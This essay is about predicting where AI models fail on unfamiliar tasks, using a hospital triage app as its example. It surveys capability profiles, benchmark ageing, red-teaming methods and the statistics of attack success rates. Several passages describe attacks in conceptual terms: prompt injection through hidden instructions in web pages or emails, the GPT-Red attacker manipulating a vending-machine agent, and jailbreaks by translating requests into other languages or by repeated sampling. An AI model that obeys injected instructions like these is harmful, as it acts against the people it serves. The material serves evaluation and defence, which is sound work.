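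Among those 15 models, the ones that reason at length before answering were the hardest to predict in an unfamiliar setting. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks. For o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and the fine-tuned Llama reached 0.70. Today's leading models are much more like o1 than GPT-4o. For them, the 0.75 is probably too high, and most of the advantage over a predictor that only reads the question may be gone, apart from the better calibration.

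It's also unclear how much of the predictive power comes from the ability scales. In the *Nature* supplement, a predictor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability still did fairly well, so some of the success comes from properties such as the number of answer options, which have little to do with what a question is about. Another version used only six of the 19 measures, including logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. On held-out benchmarks, it scored 0.74 for o1, slightly better than the full predictor's 0.71 in the preprint. Prediction therefore doesn't seem to need all 18 scales, though they may be useful for describing a model.

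### A demand profile for the hospital

The hospital could use the scales to compare the exam with its own task before testing anything. The table shows invented ratings for a typical exam question and one patient's message, and invented abilities for the general model.

| Scale | Exam question | "feeling off since lunch, arm weird" | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 4 | 3 | 5.2 |
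| Understanding text | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Finding the relevant information | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |

Every demand of the exam question is well below the model's ability, so the model will probably answer correctly. The patient's message requires less medical knowledge than the exam, but it leaves out almost everything a nurse would want to know, and the right response depends on noticing that. The demand for noticing missing information is 4 and the model's ability is 3.8, so its chance of success is probably a little under one half. The predicted weakness is that the app will confidently choose an urgency level when it should recognise that it can't tell. A high exam score doesn't reveal this weakness, because exam questions supply the facts needed to answer them.

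The profile also suggests a remedy. If the app first asked for the patient's age, when the feeling started and whether there was any pain, the message it graded might demand only a 2 on the last scale. The hospital could rate these longer messages, see whether the predicted success rate rises, and then check the prediction with real cases. Alternatively, it could send messages with a low predicted chance of success to a nurse. With an AUROC of 0.75, this would catch some failures and miss others. Given a random message the app would get wrong and a random one it would get right, the predictor would rank them in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

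The measured abilities are those of the general model, which the hospital has changed. The hospital can't easily measure the profile of its own app, because an app that can only reply with one of four urgency levels can't answer chemistry questions. It would have to test the fine-tuned model outside the app, perhaps on the shorter set of 6,179 questions that Zhou and colleagues made by removing near-duplicates. The predictor also counts every failure equally, although sending a healthy patient to hospital is far less serious than telling someone with a heart attack to rest.

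### Missing demands and missing hard questions

A predictor can only learn about demands that occur in its training questions. Most of the 20 benchmarks have a rating of 0 for understanding other minds, and only about 300 questions were usable for that curve. The 4.6 in the hospital's table would therefore be the least reliable figure, even though the ability matters there because some patients play down their symptoms. The battery is also text-only, with very little back-and-forth interaction. A random forest will still give a probability for a question unlike any in its training data, without any sign that the number is close to a guess.

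Zhou and colleagues think better coverage would make predictions as good for new benchmarks as for familiar ones, which is a plausible hypothesis. *Beyond Scores* (2026), by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, offers some support from mathematics. They divided the subject into 35 narrow abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and used three benchmarks to estimate each ability in 41 models. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.86 across benchmarks, a smaller drop than ADeLe's. However, all three benchmarks were about mathematics, so the new tasks were much more like the familiar ones than in ADeLe's test. The ability estimates became unreliable when fewer than ten questions tested an ability, and only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks.

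Very strong models are hard to measure at the top of the scales. To find the level at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need questions that it often fails. The battery has few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models of early 2025 still had success rates well above zero on those. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and they gave this imaginary point half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption makes little difference for a weak model, whose curve drops within the range of real questions, but it partly determines a strong model's ability score of 7. A current model might get nearly everything in the battery right, in which case a hospital could learn little from its profile or its rare failures about where it will fail next.

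The proposed solution is to add harder questions and rate them on a second set of levels from 5 to 10+, so old scores stay valid. Someone will have to keep doing this as models improve.

Better questions won't remove all the uncertainty. Many models give different answers to the same question on different runs, and rewording a question can change the answer even when its demand levels stay the same. Automated graders also make mistakes, which make models look less predictable than they are.

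### Filling in missing scores

Another approach ignores the content of the questions and looks for patterns in published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a published score. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers, and estimates a missing score from the products of matching numbers:

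log(s / (1 − s)) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here s is the score as a fraction, u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. When the researchers hid known scores and used the method to estimate them, half of the estimates were within 4.6 points. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to estimate the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 if the five had to be cheap to run. The median error was 4.83 points for 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and only data from before its release.

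This is impressively accurate given how noisy the published scores are. A model's score on the same benchmark can change by more than five points when the software around it changes. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and the data overrepresents popular models and benchmarks.

BenchPress can predict a new model's score on an established benchmark, which helps someone choosing between models. It can't do so for a new benchmark, because it needs several other models' scores on that benchmark to estimate v₁ and v₂. Nobody has run any model on the hospital's messages, so the hospital would first have to test several models on them, and it would then already know how well those models do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that running a benchmark shows where a model fails, which an estimated total score does not.

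The ADeLe Team defends its 18 scales against the objection that two numbers are enough to describe a model. It argues that the statistical methods behind that objection only find abilities that differ between the models in the sample. An ability that all current models have, or that none have, doesn't show up as a factor, and the number of factors changes when new models arrive. Earlier studies found three factors in one set of models and one in another. This argument is sound, but the two-number description is also compatible with the 18 scales. Companies tend to improve their models at many things at once, so average scores rise together and a couple of numbers can track them, but predicting which questions a model will get wrong takes much more detail.

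### Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

Choosing a benchmark because its name resembles the intended use is a much cruder form of prediction, and probably the most common. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested how well this works for common sense. They ran 23 open models from six families on four well-known benchmarks, including Social IQA (about people's motives and reactions) and Physical IQA (about everyday objects), and on eight other tasks that ought to need the same kind of understanding, such as detecting sarcasm or an indirect request.

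Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a simple correlation would prove little. The researchers therefore built a predictor from each model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics, then checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions. They trained the predictor on five model families and tested it on the sixth.

The commonsense scores clearly helped predict success on two of the eight tasks: working out what a character wrongly believes, and following physical events in a story. They were somewhat useful for predicting success at recognising the assumptions behind a sentence, and little use for recognising sarcasm or a speaker's emotions. For the other three tasks, the result depended on the scoring method. There was little sign that social benchmarks were especially good at predicting success on social tasks, or that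 physical benchmarks were for physical tasks.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the four benchmarks, which either leave out faulty questions or reword the original questions. Most of these versions ranked the models in much the same order as the original benchmarks. Cleaner questions are still worth having, but they didn't make the benchmarks any better at predicting performance on the other tasks.

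The emotion task had only 31 questions, which gives each model's score a standard error of up to nine points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The models were also fairly old and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Even so, the results are a reason for a hospital to be cautious about choosing a model because it scored well on a benchmark called "patient communication".

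### How test material ages

All these predictions assume that the future will resemble the test. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly that assumption fails. They used 12 datasets in which every item has a date, including news questions, patents, court cases and medical abstracts. They tested 19 open models, counting six of them twice because they ran those both with and without extended reasoning. The models stayed fixed, so any change in the scores came from the test material.

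The researchers used each model's score on one year's items to predict its score on a later year's items. The error grew steadily as the gap increased from one year to eight, and large errors became especially common. Predictions from monthly scores also became gradually less accurate as the gap grew from one month to 48. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evidence was twelve months old rather than one month old.

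Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at matching citations to the right scientific papers when the papers were more recent, but better on more recent news questions. A hospital therefore can't predict a model's score on newer material just by subtracting a few points from its score on older material.

Most benchmarks average scores over items of all ages, and this average turned out to be a poor forecast. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly data, using only the latest month's score reduced it by about a fifth, and forecasting methods that follow the trend did better still. Methods that took account of time also improved the choice of model. With yearly data, they roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one available.

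These are strong results for such a simple idea, and the hospital could apply them with little effort by keeping the date on every message it uses for testing. Last winter's messages should count for more than those from five winters ago, when patients may have had different infections and described them differently. But illnesses are seasonal, so January's messages may resemble those of the previous January more than those of the previous July. The hospital should therefore make one forecast from the most recent messages and another from the same season a year earlier, and compare both with what happens. It should also repeat the test when the model's maker releases an update, because Thomas and colleagues measured only how the material ages, not the effect of changing the model.

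## Red teaming as a search for failures on unfamiliar tasks

Suppose a hospital's app gives dangerous advice on one message in a thousand. A random sample of 600 messages then has a 55% chance of including none that trigger the failure. A red team searches for these messages deliberately. It chooses each case after seeing how the system handled the last one, instead of fixing every case in advance, so a minor error can lead it to a serious failure that nobody had thought to test for.

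### From a suspicion to a confirmed failure

A nurse who red-teams the app should write down the unwanted behaviour precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "Bad advice" is too vague, but the nurse could write "the app recommends anything less than an ambulance when nurses who read the same message would call one". The nurse then proposes a case, such as a man whose jaw has ached since he climbed the stairs and who blames his dentist. The nurse sends it through the whole app, because the fault may lie in the guideline search rather than the model. The app tells the man to see a doctor this week. Two colleagues who haven't seen that reply both say he needs an ambulance, so the case counts as a failure.

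The failure could still be a fluke, so the nurse sends the same message 20 times, then changes one detail at a time. If the app fails 14 times out of 20 when the man mentions his dentist and once out of 20 when he doesn't, his harmless explanation is probably misleading it. The app may fail for the same reason on messages that blame a pulled muscle or a heavy lunch. Forty failures with the same cause are examples of one weakness, and grouping them shows the developers what to repair. It also helps them predict failures on messages that nobody has tried, which is why red teaming can provide evidence about generalisation.

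Programs can run the same loop. In the system that Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built at Microsoft Research, one language model writes each test, the system under test responds, and another model judges the response. After a first pass over all the risk categories, the program mostly decides where to look next by a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, it draws a random number:

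θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

It then tests the category with the highest draw. The Beta distribution lies between 0 and 1 and narrows as evidence accumulates. Suppose the hospital has tried 20 messages from patients who play down their symptoms and found 6 failures, but has tried no messages about children. Draws for the first category average 0.32, while for children every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The children's category has the higher draw about 68% of the time, until a few tests show whether there is a problem there.

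To see what this adds, the team tried 76 stored cases, mostly from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model. When they replayed the cases unchanged, Kimi failed on between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. When they used the cases as starting points for an adaptive search, the failure rate was between 8.1% and 77.0%. Seven models took turns writing and judging the tests, which gave 49 combinations. The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation between combinations, and the choice of judge for only 5.6%. GPT-5.5 was by far the best writer, with an average failure rate of 57.8% on its tests, compared with 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

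A low failure rate may only mean that the red team was weak, while a high rate partly reflects the search returning to whatever has already worked. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of agents that use tools, more of the search effort went to malicious tools than to any other weakness.

### Nurses, patients and programs

Experts are most useful for finding failures that look like good answers. A nurse knows that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, so a calm, fluent reply about antacids won't reassure them. But nurses are few and expensive, and when they play patients they may still write like people who know medicine. They are likely to mention the symptom that matters, because it is hard to forget which one matters.

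Members of the public testing a medical app may mention chest pain only in the fourth sentence, or answer a question the app didn't ask. They are also easier to recruit in large numbers, and Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers. However, they often can't tell whether the advice they received was dangerous, so someone with medical training still has to grade it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites earlier work in which testers caught the failures that their background had prepared them to expect. That is a reason to recruit testers with different backgrounds, though it doesn't show how many nurses or patients a team needs.

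Programs are fast and can run indefinitely, but they used to offer mostly quantity. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which presents research from 2024, describes automated red teams that often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. They have improved a great deal since then, but they still depend on a judging model. If that model has the same gap in medical knowledge as the app, it will mark a failure as a pass. The hospital would do best to have patients supply the wording, a program generate variations of it, and nurses define what counts as a failure and grade the doubtful cases.

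### Telling a robot the same thing in other words

The clearest examples of red teaming for generalisation come from robotics, because it is usually easy to check whether a robot did a task such as opening a drawer. Many of the robots in these examples run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their developers hope the models will also work with instructions and rooms that were not in the training data.

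*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) searches for ways of phrasing an instruction that make a robot fail. GPT-4o received a picture of the scene and a bare task name, such as "turn off light", and wrote instructions that a person might give. A simulated robot tried them, and a program checked the result. When the robot failed, the researchers added the instruction to GPT-4o's prompt as an example for the next round. To avoid near-copies, they had GPT-4o write five sets of instructions each time and kept the most varied one.

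On CALVIN, a benchmark of 27 tabletop tasks, a robot model called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with the new ones. On RLBench, whose training instructions follow fixed templates, 3D-Diffuser's success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA, a much larger model, was tested on picking up a Coke can from 25 positions. It succeeded in 76% of trials with the standard instruction and 30.8% with the new ones. The new CALVIN instructions also caused many failures in GR-1, another robot model, which was not used in the search for them. This suggests that several models share the weakness.

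Some of this drop in success comes from rewording alone. When GPT-4o rephrased the CALVIN instructions, success fell to 66.9%, and that fall accounts for more than half of the total drop. The RLBench and OpenVLA figures come from the first batch of instructions, before any feedback, so they measure how fragile the robots were but not how much the search loop added. On CALVIN, further rounds did lower success.

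Karnik and colleagues then looked for causes and found that the lowest-scoring instructions tended to have several steps, rare words, adverbs, unnecessary actions or phrases that assume a human body. The robot never opened the drawer when told to grip the handle gently and pull it towards itself. They use this instruction as an example of both the adverb problem and the human-body problem, but one can't tell which caused the failure without removing "gently" and testing again. They found no clear pattern in OpenVLA's failures. One of the lowest-scoring instructions for 3D-Diffuser looks faulty, since it tells the robot to open a drawer when the task was to push something into it. Red teams have to check that their test cases are fair so that they don't count the tester's mistakes as failures of the system.

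### Forecasting failures before the robot moves

Testing a real robot in every kind of room is slow and sometimes dangerous. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to forecast the failures from pictures. They started with photographs from the robot's normal working conditions and had an image-editing model change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A second model checked that the edit was accurate. They then fed the edited pictures to the robot's control model and measured how far its internal representation of each one was from its representations of similar normal pictures. If the distance was above a threshold, the picture counted as unusual. The forecast is:

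predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures that are unusual

These robots failed about 35% of the time in normal conditions, so the team set the threshold where roughly 35% of normal pictures count as unusual. If 80 of 100 edited pictures are above it, the forecast is 20% success. A robot won't necessarily fail when a scene looks unfamiliar to it, so the team had to check this on hardware.

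Majumdar and colleagues trained two control models to grasp objects and ran each at least 20 times in each of twelve changed conditions, for more than 500 trials in all. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. The forecasts also ranked the conditions by difficulty roughly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. The team considers the errors roughly what noise would produce in so few trials. With 20 trials, chance alone produces an average error of at most about 9 points, so noise is a fair explanation for the 10-point error but not the 19-point one.

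The most useful forecast was that raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres would hurt performance more than having a person stand close by. People might well have guessed the opposite, because the training data included objects in many positions and a nearby person seems distracting. Changing the table's height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, and the person made almost no difference. The team then recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for one of the models. After further training, success in those conditions was two to seven times higher. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lights and backgrounds for which the team had collected no new demonstrations, although some of that gain may come simply from having more data.

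The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in the picture, such as a heavier object that looks the same. A hospital that flagged messages unlike those in its fine-tuning data would have the same problem, because a message can look familiar and still leave out that the patient takes blood thinners. The twelve conditions were also a fixed list. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using each round of forecasts to choose the next conditions, which would make the method a true search.

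A forecast from the first picture also misses anything that goes wrong later. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used a video model to simulate whole eight-second episodes and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce success the most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. Predicted and real success correlated at 0.86, but this result covers only four kinds of change, and the robots did better in reality than in the simulation.

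The simulator was more convincing at finding dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid with a pair of scissors inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Such confirmation is essential because the simulations last only eight seconds and the video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a newer, automatically scored simulator and real evaluations. That is excellent for comparing robots, but a simulator that ranks them correctly can still misjudge a particular scene.

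### Looking for different failures, not just more of them

A search that is rewarded only for failures tends to find the same one again and again. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, therefore reward variety as well. They describe a simulated scene by 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp. They then divide the robot's possible first impressions of a scene, as measured inside its model, into a grid of cells. The search tries to maximise:

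Σ over all cells of (highest failure rate found in the cell)

Near-identical scenes fall into one cell and count once, so finding a new kind of failure adds more than finding another similar one. The team compared this search with random variation around the normal scene and with a search that only maximised failures. Each method had 3,200 trials per robot model. The table shows how often the original models succeeded in the scenes each method found.

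| Robot model | Normal scenes | Random variation | Failures only | Failures and variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

The team kept only scenes in which a robot had both failed and succeeded at least once in four attempts. This pushes the figures towards the middle, so the comparison between rows is more informative. Random variation was enough to expose failures in π0-FAST, the most fragile of the three models. In π0.5, the most robust, random variation found only a few mild failures, while the search for variety found the most failures and the hardest scenes. The choice of search method seems to matter more as systems improve, which is a reason to distrust casual red teaming of a strong model.

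The variety also helped to fix failures. After training on its own successful attempts in the varied scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 81.8% of similar scenes held back from training, up from 38.0%. On scenes from the failures-only search, however, it improved only from 55.0% to 58.0%, and its success in normal scenes fell to 95.6%. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* describes a similar search for object shapes that cause failures in simulation. On a real robot arm, these shapes cut success from 90% to as little as 22.5%, and further training raised it back to as much as 90%.

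### Automated attackers on goals they have not practised

An automated red team is a model, so it may also fail to generalise. One trained only to make chatbots swear may be bad at making them leak data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA by training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on some attack goals and leaving others out. The user describes a goal in plain language, and another model turns the description into examples and a scoring guide. Training then rewards Qwen3-8B for attacks that succeed by that guide.

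The trained attackers also did better than the original Qwen3-8B on goals that were not part of their training. The team measured success on those goals with detection programs that had not been used in training either, so the improvement can't merely come from exploiting the usual judge. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new goals, but it is poor evidence about attacks on leading systems because the targets were small open models.

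OpenAI did something similar on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name that trains against a group of defending models, which are learning at the same time. It specialises mainly in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, whose goals and settings differed from those in its training. With a single attempt, the ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched the human competitors. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. It may have trained against the target model, GPT-5.1, so the test was new mainly in its scenarios.

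GPT-Red also worked in unfamiliar test setups. On ten data-theft tasks, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its assigned goals by manipulating a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both the training and this test, but GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks people had written for the competition. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and attempts to extract forbidden content. They also warn that it isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack. In the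 competition, people had designed the scenarios, and GPT-Red only had to write the attacks.

These attackers can therefore pursue new goals once someone has stated them, but nearly all their goals involve tricking a system into doing something forbidden. In the hospital's typical failure, a worried patient gets the wrong answer without trying to trick the system. Someone could give a similar model the goal of finding such failures, but neither study shows how well it would do.

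### Who decides what counts as a failure

Feffer and colleagues, who found that red-teaming exercises had little in common, also argued that promoting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that experts spent weeks attacking its model, even if they never tested a buyer's intended use and the company fixed none of the failures they found. A company can best answer this criticism by showing that a fix works on failures the people who made it never saw, as Zhao and colleagues did with their held-back scenes. But this doesn't help a buyer who can't find out what the testers tried, so the criticism still applies to many public announcements.

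A thorough and honest exercise can still miss failures because it tests for the wrong things. Gaikwad argues that every test starts from a threat model, a list of the harms, attacks and settings that its designers consider relevant. Searching this list more thoroughly doesn't reveal what is missing from it. Automated red teams often search such a list better than people do, but that alone doesn't support the conclusion some have drawn, that human testers are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model covers and the people a system serves.

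This mistake has also occurred with medical devices. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. The devices passed their tests, and hospitals used them for decades before a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in a language model by sending 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests produced no unsafe replies, while the translations produced 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the reported p-value of 0.0013 overstates the certainty because it assumes the 375 attempts were independent, when they were the same 75 requests in five languages.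 Another model labelled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an English-only test can miss failures, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for any language.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers learn from problems after release, and notes that attacks on GPT-4 through other languages had a 79% success rate in a 2023 study. That was a different model, so the comparison is loose. Relying on repairs after release also requires someone to report the problem first. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about harm to people far from English-speaking journalists.

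Automated tools may also become able to extend the list. OpenAI found that more capable models help to brainstorm goals for attackers, and Gaikwad's own experiment was automated once a person had chosen the languages. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as testers from those cultures do. That comparison isn't in the paper, so the claim that programs can't find the missing entries is plausible but unproven, and it may not stay true for long.

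The hospital doesn't have to wait for the answer, because it knows which languages its patients speak. An interpreter might point out that some patients describe a tight chest with a phrase that translates as "my heart is heavy", which the app could mistake for sadness. A nurse who speaks only English probably wouldn't think of that phrase. Once it is on the list, a program can produce hundreds of variations on it in a few minutes.

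## What a red-team result proves, and what finding nothing proves

A confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way. If a hospital's app tells a man with a heart attack to see a doctor this week, and does so again when a nurse resends his message, the app has that fault even if it replies well to other patients. But red teams usually report failure rates, and buyers use those rates to compare products or take a rate of zero as a sign of safety. Whether either use is justified depends on how the testers got the rate.

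### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate should be the share of attempts that a person or a program judges successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally measure the share of goals met instead, such as getting a model to help with a phishing website. Researchers may count a goal as met if any one of hundreds of attempts worked.

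If each attempt has a chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Huang and colleagues developed an attack on Meta's Llama 2 that varies how randomly the model chooses its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for an older attack called GCG. But they collected 392 responses per goal for their own attack and used another model to pick the most promising one, while they collected only one response per goal for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

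Repeating a request may be enough to get a harmful response. In one experiment, researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no attack. The judge found at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts per request, the best attack reached 88% on the same model and many stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but success with a sophisticated attack proves little if repeating the plain request works at least as often.

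Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the quantities the rates stand for are worth comparing. This usually requires the same goals, definition of success, access to the system and number of attempts. The second is measurement validity, meaning each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one does better can depend on that number. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One did better with a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by 15. This can happen because goals differ in difficulty. For example, an attack that always works on 40% of goals and never on the rest has a 40% success rate however many attempts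 it gets. An attack with a 10% chance per attempt on every goal reaches about 79% after 15 attempts.

Testers should therefore report how the rate grows with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues also offer a way to extend the curve. If A(n) is the success rate after n attempts per goal, then for a larger number N:

1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) × (n / N)^α

The testers estimate α from how unevenly the successes are spread over the goals. A small α means that the attack almost never meets many of the goals, so further attempts add little. For example, if an attack has met 70% of its goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it should meet about 88% after 1,000. In their experiments, such predictions were wrong by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals, so a hospital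 can't use one estimated for another product.

### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

A success rate can also be wrong because some of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless. The 160 requests in the study of 17 attacks included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political requests, which it classed as prohibited by OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

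Judges make mistakes too, and they may make more of them with one system than with another. If a judge catches a share t of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems both give harmful responses half the time. For the first, the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harm is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, so comparing its accuracy on the two systems would not show that the 14-point difference is spurious. Real judges have made a similar error, often mistaking a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely doing so with other models.

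False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the hospital's app fails on one message in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 100, about ten out of eleven flagged replies are fine. Nurses can correct this by reading every flagged reply. They also need to read a sample of the unflagged ones, because if the judge misses half the dangerous replies, the measured failure rate will be half the true one.

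### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Now suppose the hospital's testers send 520 messages and get no harmful answer, which is a null result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same number because AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

Let p be the share of such messages on which the app fails, and suppose that the trials are independent. Each message has a chance 1 − p of passing, so the chance of seeing no failure in n messages is:

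(1 − p)ⁿ

If the app fails on 1% of messages, a test of 520 messages has a 0.5% chance of finding no failures. If it fails on 0.1%, that chance is 59%. Finding no failures in 520 messages is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

To turn this into a bound, find the failure rate at which a clean result would have a chance of just 5%:

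(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 messages, the exact formula gives 0.57%. The hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on messages of this kind is at most 0.57%, or up to 570 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 messages with no failures.

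The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the app's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to connect the result to earlier beliefs. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of a test procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in a safe one, where "safe" means that the risk is acceptable. After n independent trials that find nothing, the ratio is:

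Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The numerator of Λ comes from the chance of a clean result if the model is unsafe, and the denominator from the chance if it is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ near zero is strong evidence of safety, and a Λ of 1 is no evidence at all. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates and starts from an even chance that the model is unsafe.

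| Procedure that found nothing | q₁ | q₀ | Trials | Λ | Chance it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, fairly common fault | 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Fixed prompts, rare fault | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Red team that separates good from bad | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Red team that usually succeeds anyway | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Red team that succeeds equally against both | 90% | 90% | Any | 1 | 50% |

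The last row shows why a high attack success rate isn't a sign of a good test. A red team that counts any advice to rest at home as a failure will find "failures" in nearly every symptom checker, including excellent ones. A good app is as likely as a bad one to produce such a failure, and as likely to produce none, so the hospital learns nothing from either result, however many attempts the red team makes.

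A good red team is much more efficient than a fixed list of prompts. One clean campaign with rates of 90% and 10% gives as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at the rare fault. But the whole campaign counts as only one trial. If a nurse sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the last reply, the messages depend on one another, so counting them as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires another nurse to start afresh without seeing the first nurse's notes.

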